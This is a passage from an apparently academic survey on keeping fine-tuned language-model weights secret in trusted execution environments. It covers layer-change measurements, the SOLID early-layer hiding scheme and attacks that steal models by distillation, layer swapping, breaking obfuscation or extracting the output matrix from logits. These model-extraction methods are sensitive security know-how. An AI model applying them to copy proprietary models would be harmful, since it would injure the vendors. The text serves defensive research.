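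Fine-tuning can change the output layer more than all the other layers combined. *Sparsity Curse* reports that supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model changed the output layer significantly, while the changes in the middle layers were widespread. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports an extreme case in a 64-layer language model fine-tuned for tutoring, where the output layer held 75% to 93% of the update's energy. The rest was spread almost evenly, with 23% to 31% of it in each quarter of the network.

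Hiding the output matrix would hide most of the change made by fine-tuning, so the late-layer rule seems to work well here. But the fine-tuning had taught the model to reproduce surface text rather than to describe teaching suited to a learner. When the model could not fit the training data by adjusting its output layer, more of the change occurred in the rest of the network. The private part may therefore be easiest to hide when the model has learned least. An attacker may also be able to recover a hidden output layer if users can see the model's scores.

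### Swapping layers, and training only some of them

Zhao and colleagues tested how much these changes matter by swapping groups of layers between the original and instruction-tuned models, as an attacker with the public model could. For OLMo2-13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

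In the tests, exchanging layers consistently did harm at either end of the network but not in the middle, across models and datasets. But the effects were so small that the knowledge test provides little evidence about shielding. Both models had already learned the answers in pretraining, so there was almost nothing private for the exchange to remove. A company should run the same test on the ability that its own data added.

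Zhao and colleagues also tested which layers were best to train. They divided each model into five equal parts and put LoRA adapters in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. For OLMo2-7B, adapters in one of the inner fifths gave 37.5% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, adapters in the middle three fifths gave 30%, compared with 27% for all layers and 22% for the fifth nearest the input. For the smallest model, adapters in only the fifth nearest the output gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

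So the layers that change most when all layers are trained are not necessarily the best ones to change. This gives a company some control over where its private weights end up. It could put adapters only in the middle of the network, keep them in the TEE and leave everything else as downloaded. This would resemble eNNclave, but with the private part in a better position for this kind of task. Nobody has tested how well such a model resists copying, and fewer private layers might be easier to relearn.

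### Reinforcement learning makes small changes everywhere

Many current reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often determine which answers succeed.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include methods that train on people's preferences between answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large reasoning model. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of weights were unchanged.

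The weights that changed were spread across the network. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The main exception was the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers between steps and hardly changed. In 2026, Wu and colleagues also found that changes in a 7-billion-parameter model were roughly equally common across the middle layers, and rarer in the embedding and output layers.

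Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting point, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. With both training methods they tried, every weight in the retrained model was within 0.0001 of its value in the model from the first run. The private part of such a model therefore consists of small changes scattered across every layer, and the remaining weights are the same as the public model's.

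### How many weights really stay the same

The measured share of unchanged weights depends on the test for equality. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this fixed threshold is unreliable for bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually store these models, because bfloat16 can record much smaller changes to small weights than to large ones. Their own test is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. Wu and colleagues later applied the fixed threshold to some of the same models, which shows how the choice of test affects the result.

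| Model | Training stage | Unchanged, fixed threshold | Unchanged, identical bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, programming | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Across all their models, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But Wu and colleagues, using the fixed threshold, found a larger share of weights unchanged in one supervised model (60%) than in one reinforcement-learning model (47%).

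The storage format also creates some of the sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.5 would have to move by about 0.002 for its stored value to change, and reinforcement learning typically uses learning rates of a few millionths. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the stored weights change in a typical training step, but almost every matrix has some that do.

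Rounding makes the sparsity partly an artefact for someone studying how models learn, but the sparsity after rounding is what matters to a company deciding what to shield, because the device holds the rounded file.

### What an even spread means for shielding

Suppose reinforcement learning has changed all 32 layers of a model equally. Shielding any four layers then hides an eighth of the total change and leaves an attacker with the rest. The effect on accuracy may not be proportional, because a few layers may account for most of it or the changes may only work together. But the size of the changes gives no reason to shield late layers rather than early or middle ones.

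A company could instead try to hide the changed weights and leave the others. If $S$ is a matrix that contains only the differences, then

$$XW_{\text{victim}}=XW_{\text{public}}+XS$$

The GPU could compute the first term with public weights while the TEE computes the second. If 80% of the weights were unchanged, computing the term with $S$ would take about 20% of the original multiplications. At the slowdown factor of 30 used earlier, and ignoring data transfer, that would take about 6 times as long as running the unprotected layer on the GPU, compared with 30 times for shielding the whole layer. The TEE would also have to mask the data it exchanges with the GPU, as TEESlice does, or the device's owner could work out $S$ from the results.

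An adapter would be much smaller. The one in TEESlice's language-model extension had about 1% as many weights as the matrix beside it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the scattered changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so no small adapter could reproduce them exactly, but the model may not need them in that form. Zhu and colleagues cite a report in which small adapters, even of the lowest possible rank, matched full training in reinforcement learning. A company that plans to shield its model would probably do better to train an adapter from the start than to extract the difference afterwards.

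Many developers fine-tune the same public models, so an attacker might try to guess how a private model's weights differ from the public ones by studying other fine-tuned models. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, with different data and methods. In one layer, the positions of the weights that changed in two models overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The public model thus partly determines which weights change.

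Wu and colleagues compared pairs of reasoning models and found that their weight updates were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. Averaging two of these models made them worse at mathematics, whereas averaging two supervised models improved them. Another company's reasoning model would therefore probably be a poor replacement for the private part of a shielded layer. For supervised models, a related public model might help an attacker more than the original public model would, so a defender should include it in the test.

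### Disguising every layer instead of choosing

If every layer holds some of the private part, it is natural to protect them all. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie et al., 2024) protects a transformer by shuffling the weights of every linear layer. The GPU runs the shuffled layers, which give correct results only if the TEE has put the input features in a matching secret order. Rearranging numbers takes far less computation than multiplying by the weights, so protecting every layer adds little overhead. In the paper's tests, an attacker did hardly any better than one who faced a fully shielded model.

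This kind of disguise is weaker than it looks, because a fine-tuned weight matrix is still close to the public one and shuffling does not change the values themselves. The attacks on ShadowNet and on ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO all exploited this closeness, and shuffles like TransLinkGuard's are the same kind of disguise. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* found that the disguised weights of fine-tuned transformers stayed correlated with the public model even when the TEE regularly changed the secret.

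The tests covered BERT, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters). The paper also proposes a stronger disguise that mixes the rows and columns of each matrix. On average, it reduced the surrogate's accuracy to that of an attacker who sees only outputs. But the researchers tested it only against the attack they had built for the older schemes, without adapting that attack, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

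## SOLID: language models protected by hiding early layers

The strongest evidence against hiding late layers comes from language models. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang and colleagues hid one or two layers at the input end of a large transformer and found that attackers did about as badly as when every layer was hidden. When they hid the same number at the output end, attackers recovered most of the model's abilities. Their system, SOLID, therefore hides early layers rather than the late ones that are usually hidden. Whether a company should do the same depends on what an attacker can replace the hidden layers with.

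SOLID was developed from EX-Priv, a method described in a 2024 workshop paper, *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*. Hiding a single layer chosen by EX-Priv protected Llama2-7B about as well as hiding all 32 layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, extended the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### A model the customer can adapt but not copy

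SOLID is for a vendor that installs its model on a customer's own machines, for example at a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere. The customer wants to fine-tune the model, which requires access to its weights, and the vendor wants to keep them secret. SOLID hides a few layers in the TEE and lets the customer fine-tune the rest.

The position of the hidden layers made little difference to how well the customer could fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning for mathematics, Llama2-70B scored 62.4% with its first two layers hidden, 62.5% with its last two hidden and 64.1% with none hidden. With all layers hidden, which rules out fine-tuning, it scored 53.2%. The vendor can therefore choose which layers to hide based on security alone.

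The attacker in these tests uses no public model and fills the hidden layers with random weights. The 51,000 training examples, half of them exam questions and half everyday instructions, are about 100 times the 500 or so queries allowed in the image benchmark. Huang and colleagues tried three forms of the attack:

- retraining the whole model
- retraining only the hidden layers
- recording what the hidden layers pass to the exposed ones, and training a replacement to produce the same numbers.

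They measure success with the distillation ratio, the copy's score on a test divided by the victim's:

$$R(I)=\frac{\text{score of the copy when the layers in } I \text{ are hidden}}{\text{score of the victim}}$$

If the victim scores 60% and the copy 15%, the ratio is 25%. The table gives the average ratio over standard tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, programming and mathematics when the attacker retrains the whole model.

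| Model | Early layers SOLID hides | Ratio with SOLID | Ratio, only last layer hidden | Ratio, everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 2 of 32 | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

SOLID hides 2.5% of Llama2-70B's parameters. Huang and colleagues call the last-layer defence DarkneTZ, although the original DarkneTZ protected image networks against membership inference. Their version hides only the last layer of Llama2-70B, but hiding the last two gives a similar result. The ratio was 74.9% with the last two layers hidden and 21.7% with the first two hidden. If an attacker with every layer exposed would score 100%, hiding the last two layers lowers the score about a third as much as hiding the first two.

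Increasing the attacker's data from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the ratio for Llama2-7B from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% under SOLID.

The attack that records the hidden layers' outputs also failed against SOLID, with a ratio of 22.4% on Llama2-70B. This attack should be the most dangerous, because it gives the attacker a correct answer to learn from for every token. But Huang and colleagues describe only one set of training settings for it, so a vendor should not assume that these outputs are safe to expose without masking like TEESlice's.

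### Where the protection starts to weaken

Huang and colleagues also tested hiding layers at different positions in each network. The next table shows the results at the start, halfway through and at the last position tested. The ratios in this table divide one average score by another instead of averaging the ratios for each test, so some are higher than in the previous table.

| Model | Layers hidden at a time | At the start | Halfway | Near or at the end | Everything hidden |
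|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 31% | 37% | 86% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 26% | 29% | 64% | 26% |
| Phi-2 | 2 of 32 | 29% | 73% | 88% | 26% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2 of 24 | 35% | 77% | 90% | 34% |
| OPT-350M | 2 of 24 | 89% | 85% | 85% | 61% |

In Llama2-7B, hiding any single layer up to layer 14 (counting from 0) gave almost full protection. The attacker's ratio rose to 51% when layer 20 was hidden and 69% for layer 24. In Mistral-7B, protection extended to later layers, with a ratio of 32% at layer 22 and 42% at layer 24. In Phi-2, only hiding the first two layers worked well, and hiding the next two instead let the attacker reach 56%.

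OPT-350M does not follow the rule. Hiding the fifth of its twelve layer pairs worked best, keeping the ratio to 81% and closing about half the gap. Hiding the last pair closed 37% of the gap, and hiding the first closed 29%. Huang and colleagues treat this as a limitation of SOLID in small models. The number of layers cannot fully explain this result, because Phi-1.5 also has 24 layers and hiding its first two protects it well.

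The point where protection weakens also depends on the ability being copied. With layer 14 of Llama2-7B hidden, the copy scored 27% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four choices per question. With layer 16 hidden, it scored 43%, close to the victim's 46%. On school mathematics, where the victim scored 20%, the copy got nothing right until the hidden layer was layer 22 or later, and it reached 16% at layer 30. Similarly, Gromov and colleagues found that deleting the deeper layers of Llama-2 models damaged mathematics much sooner than general knowledge. A vendor whose model is valuable for its mathematics therefore has a wider choice of layers to hide.

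### The theorem behind SOLID

Huang and colleagues support their results with a theorem about a simplified transformer. For $n$ tokens, let $X$ be a table with one row per token. Each layer computes

$$\varphi_i(X)=X+A_iX,\qquad A_i=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ_i(XK_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d_Q}\,\lVert X\rVert^2}\right)$$

The query and key matrices, $Q_i$ and $K_i$, determine how much each token attends to the others. The softmax makes every row of $A_i$ add up to 1, so $A_iX$ replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The layer then adds this average to the original token.

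Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common and shrinks their differences. In the proof, each layer therefore doubles the common part but multiplies the differences by at most $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ is less than 1. Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, so the common part is 2 and each differs from it by 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then after ten layers the common part is 2,048 and the differences are at most about 58. Even at that maximum, the tokens are roughly 2,106 and 1,990, which are almost the same relative to their size.

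Now suppose that the attacker has reproduced one layer imperfectly, at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way through a network with $L$ layers. If the error creates a common part, the remaining layers multiply it by about $2^{(1-\alpha)L}$, while the useful differences grow by at most $(1+\beta)^L$ over the whole network. As $L$ goes to infinity, the common part wins if

$$\alpha<\alpha^*=\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}$$

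Every token then ends up with the same list of numbers, so the output table has rank one and no longer distinguishes one token from another. By the theorem, some networks avoid this collapse beyond the critical depth $\alpha^*$, whatever the attacker's error. Huang and colleagues call the layer at this depth the transition layer.

The theorem does not give a value for $\beta$, so it cannot predict where the transition will be in a real model. If $\beta$ is 0.5, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.42, or around layer 13 of 32, which is similar to the transition in Llama2-7B. If $\beta$ is 0.9, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.07, or layer 2, which is similar to the transition in Phi-2.

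The theorem also relies on severe simplifications. Real transformers have a finite number of layers, and their feed-forward parts and value matrices transform each token's numbers and could restore lost differences. The theorem assumes that the attacker leaves the exposed layers unchanged, but the main attack retrains them.

The collapse also does not really depend on the attacker's error, because one of the proof's lemmas has the common part double in every layer, whatever that layer's weights are. By the same reasoning, the victim model would collapse too unless its input had no common part. The theorem shows that very deep stacks of pure attention tend to make tokens alike, but it gives only a weak reason to think that early errors cause this in working models.

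The theorem includes only the query and key matrices, but the experiments suggest that much of Llama2-7B's protection comes from the feed-forward weights. When Huang and colleagues hid just the query and key matrices in the first layer, the copy still reached 86% of the victim's performance. Hiding all of that layer's attention weights lowered this to 56%, and hiding the whole layer lowered it to 29%.

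A simpler explanation is that random weights add noise to the residual stream, which corrupts the input to every later layer. Noise from the first layer passes through the other 31 layers, while noise from layer 30 passes through only one. This would also make early layers harder to relearn, since the training signal has to travel back through the whole damaged network.

### Choosing how many layers to hide

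SOLID uses a score called distillation difficulty to avoid training a copy for every choice of layers. To compute the score, it fills the candidate layers with random weights, runs the model on about 1,500 texts and measures the average loss before any training. A high loss means the attacker would start from a model that performs poorly.

With all of Llama2-7B hidden, the score was 11.2. It was 11.1 with only the first layer hidden, 6.1 with layer 24 hidden and 3.1 with layer 30 hidden. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.4. SOLID selects the smallest set of early layers that, when hidden, gives a score within a chosen tolerance of the fully hidden model's, and for Llama2-7B that set is just the first layer.

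The score is much the same test as the re-randomization of layers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, and it shares the weakness of measuring the damage before the attacker repairs it. It still predicted the distillation ratio well in the four larger models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. In OPT-350M the correlation was only −0.33, so SOLID could not find the best layers there.

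The number of hidden layers also affects how much the customer gains from fine-tuning. Llama2-7B fine-tuned for mathematics scored 29.0% with its first layer hidden but 21.8% with its first five hidden, close to the 20% it scored without fine-tuning. Hiding extra layers as a precaution would therefore remove most of that gain.

### An attacker who has a related public model

All the victim models in these tests are public, so an attacker missing the first layer of Llama2-7B could download it. Treating the models as secret reasonably simulates a vendor that pretrained its own model and never released it, but is a poor test for a vendor that fine-tuned a public one.

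The second kind of vendor is probably more common. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, a 2025 paper on recovering users' inputs from a model's internal activations, says most target models probably derive from public ones because pretraining is so expensive. Its attacker therefore first checks for a known base model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, which shares an author with SOLID, assumes an attacker who can identify the public starting model by fingerprinting, or recognizing it from its characteristic behaviour or weights. None of the attacks on SOLID, including those in its appendices, uses a related public model to fill in the hidden layers.

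Research on combining models suggests that such an attack would often work. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 to 40,000 mathematics problems in English. They then restored the first five and last two of its 32 layers to their public values, and the model kept its improvement in mathematics. If a vendor had hidden those seven layers, an attacker could have replaced them with the public ones and gained the new ability without querying the model.

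The result might differ for other kinds of private data. When Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on instructions in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu or Japanese, the attention weights changed most in the first and last few layers. A vendor that had taught a public model a new language might therefore benefit from hiding early layers. Bandarkar and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning was short, so the layers had little time to diverge. After longer training, public layers might fit less well with the fine-tuned ones.

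Layers could still be exchanged in a later experiment with far more training. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to reason in different languages, using about 10 billion tokens for each copy. They then moved a block of middle layers from the English copy into the others without further training. The French model's average score rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, and the Swahili model's from 67.0% to 69.1%. A thief missing those layers could therefore have done better with a related model's layers than with the victim's own. The experiment did not replace early layers, where the changes from fine-tuning differed more between languages than in the middle layers, so whether early layers can also be exchanged remains unknown.

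These two studies make SOLID's central assumption look unsafe for a fine-tuned model, although neither was about theft and both replaced layers in models that came from the same base. The vendor could check by repeating the distillation-difficulty test on its own task, with the public model's weights in place of random ones. If the loss barely rises, hiding those layers gives little protection.

### When the base model really is secret

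The experiments are more relevant to a vendor that did pretrain its own model, but the attacks are still weak. A ratio of about 22% is close to what guessing would give, so it doesn't mean the attacker recovered a fifth of the model. With all of Llama2-70B hidden, the copy scored 51% on a test with two choices per question, 23% on MMLU and almost nothing on mathematics, programming or factual recall.

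This baseline is low because the attacker trains a 70-billion-parameter model from random weights on 51,000 examples. A real thief would start with a public model. In the paper's tests, Mistral-7B averaged 60.6% and Llama2-7B averaged 51.4%, so a thief who wanted Llama2-7B's general abilities could download Mistral-7B instead and have a ratio of about 118%. Whole-model shielding would therefore be worth much less than these tests suggest, unless the protected model was better than every public one or could do something they could not.

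Random weights may also be a bad starting point for the missing layer. Because of the skip connections, an attacker could initialize the layer to add nothing, so that its input passes through unchanged, and train it from there. This would avoid passing noise to the later layers. Judging by the layer-removal experiments, it would probably help most with middle and deeper layers, and the first layer may be harder to skip.

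An attacker could also stitch the early layers of a different public model onto the exposed layers. Stitching has worked well between image networks but has had mixed success between language models. The attacks tested on SOLID include neither option, so its resistance to an attack using 500,000 examples shows only that one particular way of relearning the layer still fails with more data.

### Why image networks seemed to show the opposite

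Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the first four layers of an image network closed only about 10% of the gap, while SOLID closes nearly all of it by hiding one or two. The tests differed in both architecture and attacker. In the image benchmark, the attacker replaced the hidden layers with public ones that already fitted fairly well, whereas in the SOLID tests the attacker had to learn them from scratch.

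SOLID therefore measures how hard a layer is to relearn, not how general its features are. An early layer can be so general that every public model has a good substitute for it, yet still be very hard to learn from 51,000 examples. The 2014 ImageNet experiment showed both properties, since early layers borrowed from another network worked well and frozen random ones did not. Tamkin and colleagues' results for BERT also support this distinction.

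The results for late layers agree more closely across the two kinds of network. In both, hiding only the last layer left the attacker with most of the victim's abilities. Hiding many late layers can work. Huang and colleagues tested a scheme that exposed the first six layers of Llama2-7B and hid the other 26. It kept the ratio to 24.4%, but a vendor would have to run over 80% of the model in the TEE.

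### What the outputs give away

A language model's outputs can also reveal its output matrix, the layer after the last transformer block. This weakens the case for hiding that layer alone. *Stealing part of a production language model* writes the model's output scores for a prompt $p$ as $\mathbf{W}\cdot g(p)$, where $\mathbf{W}$ is the output matrix and $g(p)$ is the list of $h$ internal numbers the model computes for $p$.

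The attack works because the number of possible tokens is much larger than $h$. Suppose a toy model has two internal numbers and five possible tokens. Each answer contains five scores, but every set of scores is a combination of the same two columns of $\mathbf{W}$, so all the answers lie on one plane. An attacker can find that plane by collecting enough answers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the same method reveals both $h$ and $\mathbf{W}$, up to a change of coordinates. The final normalization step puts the internal numbers on a sphere, which lets the attacker narrow the remaining uncertainty to a rotation or reflection.

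This is easier when the output matrix is the only hidden part of the model, because the attacker can compute $g(p)$ with the exposed layers and solve for $\mathbf{W}$ directly, with no uncertainty about coordinates. In Llama2-7B, $g(p)$ contains 4,096 numbers, so about 4,096 sufficiently different sets of scores would be enough in principle.

The attack is simplest when users can see a score for every token, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct the full scores from the probabilities of the top few tokens. It is unclear how far commercial providers have restricted these outputs since 2024. On a customer's machine, a vendor could run word selection inside the TEE and release only the chosen word, which would block this direct calculation but not slower copying from the generated text. SOLID has no hidden output matrix for the attack to recover, because it leaves the late layers exposed.

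Hiding weights at either end of the model also does little against privacy attacks that use only the outputs. In a membership inference test on Llama2-7B, where random guessing scores 50, the attack scored 72.3 against SOLID. It scored 72.2 against the scheme that hid the last 26 layers, even though that scheme also added noise to the outputs.
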